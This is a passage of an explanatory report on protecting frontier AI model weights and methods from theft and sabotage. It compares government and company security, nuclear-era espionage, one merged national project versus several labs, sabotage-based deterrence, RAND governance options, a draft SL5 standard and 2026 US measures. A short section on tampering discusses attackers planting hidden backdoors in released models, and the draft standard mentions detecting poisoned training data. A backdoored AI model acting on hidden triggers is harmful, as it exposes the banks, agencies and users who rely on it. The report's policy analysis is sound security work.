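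Finding a flaw is only one step in a break-in, so the official claimed much less than Warner did. Warner's account could still be true, because the official did not say that Mythos had failed to exploit the flaws. Both accounts are second-hand or anonymous. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

The public still doesn't know when the test took place, which systems it covered, how serious the flaws were, whether anyone has fixed them or where Mythos started. Because of the air gap, the testers may have given Mythos a connection inside the network or a copy of the network's software, while a foreign hacker would have to cross the gap first. If Mythos started inside, the test is better evidence of what an insider or a smuggled program could do than of how easy the networks are to enter.

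Even the cautious version is evidence against the idea that classified systems are secure by default. Old software on an isolated network can keep its flaws for years, partly because updates have to cross the air gap and partly because few outsiders can examine it. Testing with a frontier model helps the government find these flaws before attackers do, but it requires a company's cooperation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), the New York Times reported in June that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

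### Hidden successes and hidden failures

A list of known breaches makes governments look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because it leaves out the secrets they kept. Some of these successes become public later. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park in Britain helped break German codes during the Second World War. Germany did not find out, and the public did not learn the full story until the 1970s.

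Britain's secret work on public-key cryptography is a smaller example, but closer to protecting an algorithmic insight. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the intelligence agency GCHQ invented the technique, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, but academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so Britain had the method to itself for only a few years. Outsiders could likewise rediscover secret AI methods even if nobody leaks them.

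Security failures can also stay hidden. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's internal history claimed that quick action had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*), but Fuchs was already a spy when officials wrote it. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, and historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fourth atomic spy*. At Bletchley Park, John Cairncross passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union undetected.

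These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. The public record can show how state security fails, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate to compare with that of companies.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises the comparison. On security, some parts of the comparison are much more accurate than others.

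| Feature | Atomic bomb | Frontier AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ingredient | Nobody can copy plutonium | Anyone with access can copy weights | No |
| Designs and methods | Spies passed on drawings and explanations | Spies can pass on code and training methods | Yes |
| Noticing a theft | Missing material can show up in a stock check | The original file stays in place | No |
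| Staff | The government recruited much of a small field in wartime | Most experts work for companies and can change jobs | Partly |
| Equipment | The project built its own factories | Projects buy chips from commercial suppliers | Partly |
| Users | The military kept a few weapons under guard | Customers may number in the millions | Only if the public can't use the model |

Fuchs could describe the bomb but couldn't hand over the plutonium, so the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium itself. Someone who stole model weights would have the finished model and could copy it for free, though running the copies would take chips. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of theft, and it means that the one or two years atomic spies saved may greatly understate what a rival would gain from stealing weights, at least until the model went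 out of date.

The comparison is much closer for algorithmic insights, which people can leak as they did the implosion design. Los Alamos suggests that fences and censorship would not reliably protect such insights from people who sympathised with a rival or objected to the project. Late in life, Hall said he had wanted to prevent one country from dominating the world. Wellerstein is wary of taking that explanation at face value, but the same argument could easily persuade a researcher at a single, secret AI project.

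The bomb project also shows that secrecy can attract attention. In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin about a possible bomb after noticing that British and American scientists had largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If leading AI researchers suddenly left their companies and stopped publishing, rivals would draw a similar conclusion. A government probably couldn't hide that it had started a project, though it could hide the details of the work.

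Wartime physics was also much easier to isolate than frontier AI, which already has large commercial laboratories, foreign staff and civilian suppliers. Many people who know the current methods would remain outside a state-run project, so the government would protect only later discoveries unless it also restricted those people. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a useful and adaptable capability to the public.

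### What is known about China

China is the most important country for this comparison after the United States, but little is publicly known about how it protects state-directed AI work. The reported travel limits on researchers are among the few specific measures that are public.

The Chinese state has wide powers to protect a project. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the government can restrict travel and monitor communications with fewer legal limits than in the United States. Its counterintelligence can also be very effective. In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed at least a dozen CIA informants between late 2010 and the end of 2012.

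The Chinese government's computer security has failed badly at times. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered more than 23 terabytes of data, supposedly from the Shanghai police and covering a billion people. Journalists confirmed some of the records, and security researchers found that the database had been accessible online without a password. In 2024 someone published internal files from I-Soon, a private company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese government agencies. Neither case involved AI laboratories, so they show only that the Chinese state and its contractors make some of the same basic mistakes as their American counterparts.

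Several leading Chinese companies also release the weights of their models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal the weights of a released model. The companies' methods and unreleased models are still worth protecting, and sabotage remains a risk. If the Chinese government began to treat these models as state secrets, the first visible sign would probably be an end to the public releases.

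## Whether one large government project would be safer than several companies

Most proposals for a large national AI project would both merge companies and put them under government protection, so it is easy to credit the merger with benefits that come from the protection.

### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a merged project in 2024, in "IV. The Project", part of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this to resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation.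 He offered this mainly as a forecast, and as of late 2026 the companies remain separate.

Aschenbrenner also argues that security alone justifies a government project. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI model if that were its top priority, even after a private crash programme to protect them. The expert believed only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner reasons that the government can vet staff, imprison leakers and guard data centres, and that the NSA knows how states attack. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect. He also thinks private companies could probably stop ordinary economic espionage, so his case depends on China making a much greater effort.

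His other argument is that competition discourages companies from adopting security controls that slow their research. The country would gain if every company accepted a 10 per cent slowdown, because a lead that grows more slowly is better than one that a thief can wipe out. A single project has no domestic rival to fall behind, so it could accept the delay more easily. But a rule that bound every company would have much the same effect. A single project racing China could also still cut corners on security, as General Groves did when he cleared Oppenheimer.

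The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends an AGI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. All 12 commissioners approved this first recommendation, which calls on Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its two named measures would let officials sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and have the defence secretary give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders. The recommendation doesn't mention merging companies or protecting secrets, so Congress could adopt it in full and still have several companies, with more money but the same defences as before.

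In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, though the paper is sometimes read as a third argument for pooling. She assumes the government has already done so and asks how to limit the dangers. She warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would. She wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for stolen model weights, military threats and sabotage by hostile states.

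Hastings-Woodhouse also explains how one project could become the only one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president might be able to direct so much computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it is disputed whether the law allows this. This matters for security because companies outside the project would still be targets. If three companies merged and two others carried on separately, there would still be three projects to steal from.

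Together, these arguments support government protection much more strongly than they support a merger. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a website on defence and foreign policy, similarly compares AGI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that light regulation can't protect them from Chinese spying and sabotage. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle how many laboratories there should be.

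### What a merger would change

In Forethought's 2024 analysis, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that merging the companies' projects into one would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. They also expect the single project to have more money for security than any one company and closer access to the government's best defences. One reader added that its engineers would have to check only one set of software libraries, instead of one for each of three companies.

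They also give several reasons why a merger might not help:

- Rivals might attack a single project harder, since it would be more important.
- They might also attack sooner, leaving it less time to build its defences.
- It might employ more people and use more buildings than the companies it replaced.
- The government could provide or require strong security at several companies, and research could make that security cheaper for all of them.

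Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger could make theft of the weights either more or less likely. They guess that centralising would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they list security first among the ways they could be wrong. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note, and the two researchers say they aren't security experts.

A merger into one government project is more likely to keep model weights away from criminals and smaller states than from China. Better defences shut out weaker attackers first, and China is one of the strongest and might respond to a merger by trying harder. Stopping the weaker attackers would still be a large benefit, because fewer dangerous groups would get the model. But the limited protection against China weakens the argument politicians use most, which is about China.

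### How growth can cancel the benefit

A simple score with invented point values illustrates how a merged project could give attackers more ways in than the companies it replaced. Each project gets 10 points for the systems it needs regardless of size, such as its login system and its main store of model weights, plus one point for every thousand staff, since a spy could recruit or trick any of them.

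| Arrangement | Total staff | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 15,000 | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| One project with the same staff | 15,000 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| One project that has grown | 35,000 | 10 + 35 = 45 |
| One project that has grown further | 40,000 | 10 + 40 = 50 |

Merging the three companies removes 20 points from their combined attack surface, and every thousand extra staff adds one back. The merged project's attack surface equals that of the three companies at 35,000 people and is larger at 40,000.

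A reader objected that Davidson and Hadshar should hold total resources fixed when they compare one project with several. That is the right way to measure the effect of merging alone, and it favours one project by 25 to 45. Hadshar replied that a government would probably centralise AI to beat China, and would add a lot of money and people at the same time. The Manhattan Project shows how large a national effort can get, though most of its workers built or ran factories.

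The result also depends on the invented points. If each project's fixed systems counted for only 2, a merged project would lose its advantage at 19,000 staff. If they counted for 30, it would keep the advantage until 75,000. The score also leaves out how well the project guards each way in. If government defences halved the risk from each one, the project with 40,000 staff would have a risk equivalent to 25 points. The score also counts every employee equally, although a builder who never enters the computer halls is much less useful to a spy than a researcher. The score is a good reason to doubt that one project must have a smaller attack surface than three, but it can't be used to predict which would be safer.

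### One theft is enough, but one stoppage isn't

Merging several projects into one lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of stoppage. Suppose each project, merged or not, has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that three separate projects all avoid theft is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 48.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single project.

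Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of a saboteur stopping its work. With three projects, the chance that saboteurs stop all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. With a single project, the chance of losing everything is 20 per cent.

| Number of projects | Chance that thieves rob at least one | Chance that saboteurs stop all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
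| 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |

If the projects in each row are equal in size, the average loss from sabotage is one-fifth of the country's capacity in every row. A country with several projects often loses part of its capacity but almost never all of it, while a country with one usually loses nothing but sometimes loses everything. A country afraid of falling behind a rival for six months has good reason to prefer several projects, and a country mainly afraid of a terrorist group getting a dangerous model has good reason to prefer a single project.

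Three companies would each have to cut their risk of theft to about 7 per cent to match the single project's 20 per cent, and five companies would each have to cut theirs to about 4 per cent. These figures assume the companies' models are equally good. If one company is well ahead, its security matters most, because a thief who robs another company gets a weaker model.

A single government project could train models at three distant sites. Drones or a power failure would then be about as unlikely to stop all its work as to stop all the work at three companies. But the sites would probably share managers, passwords and software, so an intruder who got control of those could reach all three. Each site with a full copy of the weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

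### The weakest link

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis didn't believe that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. Another gave an example with admittedly made-up numbers. If a thief had a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance against each of three because the thief had to divide their efforts, they would still have a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one model.

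The weakest company can account for much of the total risk. Suppose the yearly chances of theft at three companies are 5, 15 and 40 per cent, which average 20 per cent. The chance of theft from at least one of them is about 52 per cent. If the government made the weakest company cut its risk to 10 per cent, the total would fall to about 27 per cent without a merger, closing most of the gap with the original average of 20 per cent.

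Hadshar replied that several projects don't need to be as secure as one, so long as each is secure enough. If three companies can all keep China out, it hardly matters that a single project might have been even more secure. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5.

Her argument is sound, but the estimate is a guess. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, so there is no working example for even one project to copy, let alone five. Some of what SL5 needs is scarce, including people who understand how the best spy agencies attack. Companies can share other parts, such as the design of a secure device to hold the weights. The government already vets staff at many private contractors, so working with more than one company wouldn't be new. Protecting several projects at SL4 therefore seems realistic, while SL5 is much more speculative.

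Having more projects means more people who could leak. This applies particularly to methods, because several companies may discover the same method independently, and a spy needs a source at only one of them. A single project would give spies fewer chances to steal any particular method. But it would combine the best methods of all the companies, so a spy who got past its internal compartments would find far more than any one company has now.

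### Shared suppliers and chosen targets

The calculations above treat each attack as a separate event, but companies share suppliers such as TSMC and ASPEED. One compromised supplier could let an attacker into several companies at once.

Suppose half of each project's 20 per cent risk comes from a supplier that all three share. The supplier then has a 10 per cent chance each year of letting attackers into all three. In a year when it doesn't, each project still has a separate chance of about 11 per cent of being breached.

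| | Three separate projects | Three that share a risky supplier | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves rob at least one | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |
| Saboteurs stop all of them | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

The shared supplier makes the risks of three projects more like those of one. The chance of at least one theft falls, because thefts tend to happen together, but the chance of losing all three projects is more than 12 times as high. Companies that used different chips and software would regain some protection against a total stoppage, but would have more products to inspect.

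A merger wouldn't remove the risk of compromised suppliers. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built on existing supply chains could inherit compromised parts. They also believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all of America's frontier laboratories. Outsiders can't check this, but if they are right, a merger would bring spies from several companies into one organisation, where one of them might gain access to all the companies' combined work. New vetting would probably remove some of them, but it could miss others, as British and American vetting missed Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

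A thief will also usually study all the companies and put most effort into the one that offers the best model for the least trouble. How much several projects force an attacker to spread its effort depends on its resources. The top cyber powers can mount enough ordinary state operations to attack three companies at full strength as easily as one. They can mount far fewer top-priority operations, and might have to choose which company to target. The reader's assumption that the chance falls from 50 to 33 per cent when there are three targets therefore makes more sense for the rarest and most dangerous attacks.

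Having several independent projects protects best against accidents and limited attacks, and much less against a war, because an attacker can strike them all at once. Three unrelated accidents in one year are very unlikely, but a state at war could attack every large data centre in the same week. The drones that damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf in 2026 hit more than one country within days.

### Tampering and insiders

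Tampering with a model is like stealing one in that the attacker needs to succeed only once. If three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of releasing a model with a hidden backdoor, the chance that at least one does is again 48.8 per cent. Banks and government offices that use the backdoored model are exposed even if the other two companies' models are clean.

Tampering with at least one model is more likely with three companies than with one project, but the damage would probably be smaller. If each company had a third of the users, a backdoor in one company's model would affect only that third, and those users could switch to another model once somebody found the backdoor. A backdoor in a single project's model would affect everyone who used frontier AI, and they would have no equally good model to switch to.

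The number of projects also affects whether anyone catches an insider. Davidson and Hadshar think a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because there would be no rivals to expose it. But they point out that strong competition can also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because a chief executive in a race has a good excuse for skipping checks.

To replace some of the outside scrutiny that a single project would lose, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an internal audit team, a board of technical experts whose authority comes from Congress, and a protected channel for staff to raise concerns through a representative, anonymously if they wish. For urgent warnings, she cites a US system called CRITIC, which sends intelligence alerts to top officials. In its first year, the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half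 hours to less than one. A fast channel helps only if its recipients want the warning, so an employee who suspects the project's own leaders would need another way to raise the concern.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some people think the threat of sabotage could make the world safer. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states use this threat to deter each other from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each can destroy the other.

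Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have a strong reason to stop a rival's AI project before it finishes, because the rival might come to dominate all the others or lose control of its AI, which might harm everyone. These states could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these attacks are easy enough that the major powers can already threaten each other's projects. A state has less reason to try for dominance if it knows its rivals will stop it.

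The threat can keep the peace only if states know what would provoke an attack and can see that others are staying within the limits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore favour clear warnings, openness about what large data centres are doing, and building them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want strong protection for model weights, so that terrorists can't steal them, but their plan requires that data centres remain possible to sabotage. Harris and Harris, by contrast, want builders to make data centres much harder to attack.

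The main objections are these:

- **Rivals may not see the danger in time.** Satellites can spot a missile silo or a huge data centre, but they can't see a better algorithm. A state might strike a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long.
- **Nobody knows where the limit is.** Companies improve their models in many small steps, and no particular step is clearly a bid for dominance.
- **Sabotage may not work for long.** A project with several sites and saved checkpoints can resume its work. Even after Stuxnet, experts couldn't agree how much time Iran had lost.
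- **An attack could start a war.** Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous, so leaders may not believe the threat. If they do, they may prepare to strike first.
- **The threat rewards hiding and hardening.** A state that fears sabotage can scatter its computers, put them underground or hide its progress, all of which make the threat weaker and its intentions harder to read.

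Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty, because a government might hold back if there was even a fair chance that a rival would ruin a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Training a frontier model also still takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and spies can learn about the rest of the project. This argument is plausible for now, but becomes less so if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, or if security improves enough to keep spies out.

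Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment after an attack, while this plan requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at something that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. The attacks on data centres in 2026 don't settle the question, because they took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI partly because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage. If they are right about how states behave, a large national project would be the arrangement most likely to provoke an attack.

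### Whether a state project invites attack

A rival could attack an AI project because of what its models can do, or because of what the project reveals about its government's plans. If only the models matter, ownership doesn't affect the rival's incentive to attack. One reader made this argument to Davidson and Hadshar, saying that they should compare a single project with several equally capable ones. The incentive to steal the models would then be the same, and the reader thought the single project would be safer because it would have better defences.

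Davidson and Hadshar replied that the decision to centralise would itself change China's behaviour. If the US government put everything into one AGI project, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that AGI was decisive and that America meant to dominate, so they would probably try harder to steal the weights than if private companies had built the same models. The reader found this plausible but said it wasn't really about incentives, and Davidson and Hadshar changed the word in their post to "motivation".

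Their view has some historical support. The silence of Western physicists was enough to alert Flerov to a possible bomb, and the US-China commission's proposal would be much easier to interpret because it publicly calls for a race. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous rivalry more likely. On this view, Aschenbrenner's forecast could help create the threat he wants a government project to defend against. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that several threats to humanity in the twentieth century were not removed because governments treated them as matters of national defence.

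But China already has strong reasons to attack American companies. Those companies have the best models, and Chinese companies are already copying the models through distillation. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese spying to increase sharply once China's leaders understand AGI, whoever owns the laboratories. If so, keeping development private would delay the strongest attacks without preventing them.

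The line between company and state targets is also becoming less clear. The Trump administration has encouraged leading AI companies to work with the Energy Department's national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that these labs remain central to America's nuclear deterrent. If a rival sees such a company as part of the American military, private ownership may not protect it. In a war, a private data centre that supports military operations can become a lawful target.

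State ownership may also deter some attackers. Sabotaging a government site is a more direct attack on a country than hacking a business, so a rival might expect heavier retaliation. The fear of retaliation matters most for bombing or open cyberattacks, but does little to discourage spying, which states expect of each other and the victim may never notice.

Better defences can make up for only a limited increase in attacks. Suppose a company faces two serious attempts to steal its weights each year, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 36 per cent. If a government project halves the chance of success to 10 per cent but faces five attempts a year, its risk is 41 per cent. With four attempts it would be 34 per cent, so in this example the government project is safer unless it faces more than twice as many attempts. Nobody knows how much a national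 project would change the number of attempts, which makes this disagreement hard to settle.

The most dangerous time would probably be the first two years. Rivals could react as soon as the government announced a merger, but reaching even SL4 could take 18 months or more. Meanwhile, engineers would be copying weights and code from several companies into shared systems, new staff would be waiting for clearances, and many people would have temporary access that nobody had reviewed properly. A reader pointed out that early thefts would matter less because the models would be weaker. Hadshar wasn't confident that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

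A government could reduce this risk by strengthening security at each company before announcing a merger. The stronger security would be useful even if the merger never happened.

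## Ways for governments and companies to share the work of security

A government can strengthen a company's security without owning the company or merging it with its rivals. It can set rules and send inspectors, make security a condition of its contracts, or offer help that companies can't buy. None of these approaches has a long record in frontier AI, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries, a draft standard and a few recent agreements.

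### Four models from RAND

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compares how the United States enforces security at chemical plants, nuclear plants, hospitals, power companies and defence contractors, among others. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, industry and cybersecurity, though relatively few of them worked at AI companies. It outlines three ways to enforce security standards at AI developers, and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation.

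| | Enforced standards | Approval for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | A new regulator, under a law passed by Congress | The White House budget office, through federal purchasing rules | A consortium of AI developers | Each company, guided by voluntary standards |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and test attackers | Accredited outside assessors, then a government office | Accredited outside auditors, then a committee | Nobody outside, unless the company asks |
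| What happens on failure | A deadline, then fines, publicity or a halt to work | Loss of approval to serve agencies | Loss of the certificate, and publicity | Only commercial damage |
| Closest earlier regime | Rules for chemical and nuclear plants | Approval of cloud services | Payment card standards | Groups that share warnings of attacks |
| Where it failed | The chemical plant rules lapsed in 2023 | Delays led agencies to use unapproved services | Firms with serious flaws got certificates | Few firms relied on the warnings |
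| RAND's rating for security | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |

If governments enforced security standards, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would face the strictest rules. They would have to plan for attacks by foreign states, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government specialists test their systems by attacking them. The regulator could stop them from training or releasing models until they fixed a critical fault.

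That power would probably matter more than the fines. In the study's example, the fine for the worst failures starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day. A company that took a month to fix a fault would pay $160 million, far less than the $1 billion a year for the security programme in the earlier example.

Enforcement also needs enough staff and a law that stays in force. Congress let the chemical plant rules expire, and a 2020 review found that officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. The US health department enforces security rules for patient records at more than a million organisations, but at one point it had only 60 investigators. Staffing should be less of a problem in frontier AI, because a small expert team could inspect every developer.

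Approval for federal use would not need a new law. It also has the highest security target of the four approaches, since a developer whose model handled secret or top-secret material would have to reach SL5, compared with about SL3 or SL4 under the enforced standards. But a developer could avoid the requirement by turning down that work, and because nobody has reached SL5, demanding it might leave the government with no supplier.

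This arrangement would close a gap in the current rules. Government agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but developers don't have to apply all the same controls to the systems where they build the models. A backdoor planted during training could therefore reach an agency through an approved service.

An industry consortium would know the technology better than most officials, but it would have little power over its members. An electricity industry body ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the body the power to penalise companies. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used for certification missed known flaws.

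These cases suggest that someone independent has to check an organisation's security. The Defense Department let its contractors assess their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections, such as a second login check. The health department found similar problems when it began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produced the best security, because little of the data is public, so their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.

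### Help that only a state can give

Intelligence agencies can tell a company whether a foreign state has made it a priority target, which would help its managers decide how much to spend on security. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get elsewhere and too few of these broader judgements. To share them, an agency has to get security clearances for some of the company's staff or write a version that doesn't reveal its sources. The company can then search its systems for signs of an attack and report what it finds, which adds to what the agency knows.

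The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that this exchange should cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise, Chinese hackers might know more about the most advanced American models than American leaders do. The article also recommends making one agency responsible for helping AI developers, so that a company under attack knows whom to call.

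Companies already pay specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Some government teams can also imitate methods described in classified reports and spend longer on a test. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, while a team from the cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months testing one federal agency. A longer test is more realistic for a company that fears state hackers, who may stay hidden for years.

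The government can also help companies vet their staff. A company with a classified contract can sponsor some of its staff for security clearances, and the government already screens certain private employees, such as transport workers. A similar check for AI researchers could use official records without giving the researchers access to state secrets. It would still leave open how to handle the many researchers who are foreign citizens.

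### The draft SL5 standard

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach RAND's highest security level. The SL5 Task Force is trying to prepare for such an effort. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

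In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard. They want companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart gave a target of three years or less, so the date may have slipped by up to a year. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those for buildings and chips. Unlike RAND's scale, it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

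| Area | What the draft requires | What is still undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Enclaves on an air-gapped network, each inside one building, that run only tested and signed code | The exact limit on outgoing data |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line | Proof that a long-distance link can withstand a leading state |
| AI chips | Memory that the host computer can't read, and protection against physical tampering | Chips that meet all the requirements |
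| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two authorised people present at all times in secure areas | Private vetting strong enough for SL5, and a way to vet foreign citizens to the same standard |
| Incoming data | A separate holding area where software checks everything and people review suspicious items | A reliable way to detect poisoned data |
| Buildings | Sealed walls, shielding against leaked signals and double-door entrances | A credible way for a company to certify its own site |

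The limit on outgoing data could make it very hard to train one model at several sites. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates, and a full set can be as large as the model. One full exchange for the two-terabyte model would use up 20 years' allowance under RAND's example limit for SL4. The draft would require staff to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative.

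The rules would also prevent researchers from writing and running code directly inside an enclave, because someone would have to test and sign it first. AI systems could run experiments in confined areas elsewhere on the air-gapped network. This arrangement is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which might gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The draft doesn't explain how a company could serve the public at SL5.

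Certification is the weakest part of the draft. Officials outside the project decide whether a government SCIF meets the standard, but the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager decide. That person would be under pressure to approve a building the company needed urgently. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification as an open question. They also say that companies may need the government's help to vet staff well enough, so even a privately run SL5 project might depend on the state.

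### Company models at government sites

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI said its researchers with security clearances would advise on the work and review how the laboratories used the model for nuclear security. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

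OpenAI and the laboratory have not published the full contract, so outsiders can't tell who controls the encryption keys, whether OpenAI can inspect the machine, or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. These terms matter because the arrangement gives the weights, the company's most valuable file, to another organisation.

The guards and isolation at Los Alamos protect the copy of OpenAI's model there and the questions scientists ask it, but OpenAI still has to protect its other copies. An extra copy at a very secure site can't lower the overall risk of theft unless the company moves its other copies there too. The arrangement is still evidence that a company can supply a model to a classified site without moving its staff or giving up ownership.

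In the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department provides much more of the system. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the department to build and run a platform that links its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Companies supply chips, software and models, and the department decides who may use the platform. The order requires the department to vet users and set cybersecurity rules for outside partners.

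These rules cover the shared platform, but not the data centres where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their frontier models. Even the national laboratories are not purely state-run, because contractors operate 16 of the department's 17. The Genesis Mission is therefore better evidence of how a government can control access to company technology than of how it would protect a frontier training run.

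### The American measures of 2026

In 2026 the US government focused more on who could use frontier models and what the models could do than on how companies protected the weights. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and depends on how well a model does on a classified test of hacking ability, according to R&D World (2026).

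Early access could help officials warn a company that its new model will attract stronger attackers, but the government might have little time to act. The median gap between frontier releases from a leading company was 49 days in 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World, so a 30-day review could take up most of the time between two models.

The restriction on foreign nationals that month had a more immediate effect, leading Anthropic to shut off certain models for everyone. A company that sells access through software often doesn't know its users' nationalities, especially when the customer is another business. Americans and users in allied countries therefore lost access to the models along with users in rival countries.

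A rule based on nationality can also affect a company's own staff. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. If officials applied a similar rule to a frontier model, some of the engineers who built it might need permission to keep working on it. The rule could prevent some spying by staff, but it would not stop a hacker who copied the weights without an account.

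The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force, and its published milestones don't cover protecting model weights. The auditors that the six companies agreed to hire could still choose to examine security, and a company's board could require them to. The published task of Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force doesn't include setting security standards for companies.

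The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. It aims to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI technology, and will work with Clayton's group, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The announcement, as Engadget reports it, places no security duties on companies. The task force could bring more cases like the one against Linwei Ding, but prosecutors usually act only after a theft.

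### Which security rules are binding

As of November 2026, no federal law appears to require American AI companies in general to protect their model weights to a set standard. Two earlier rules came closer to doing so. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An export rule issued that month set security conditions for storing the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

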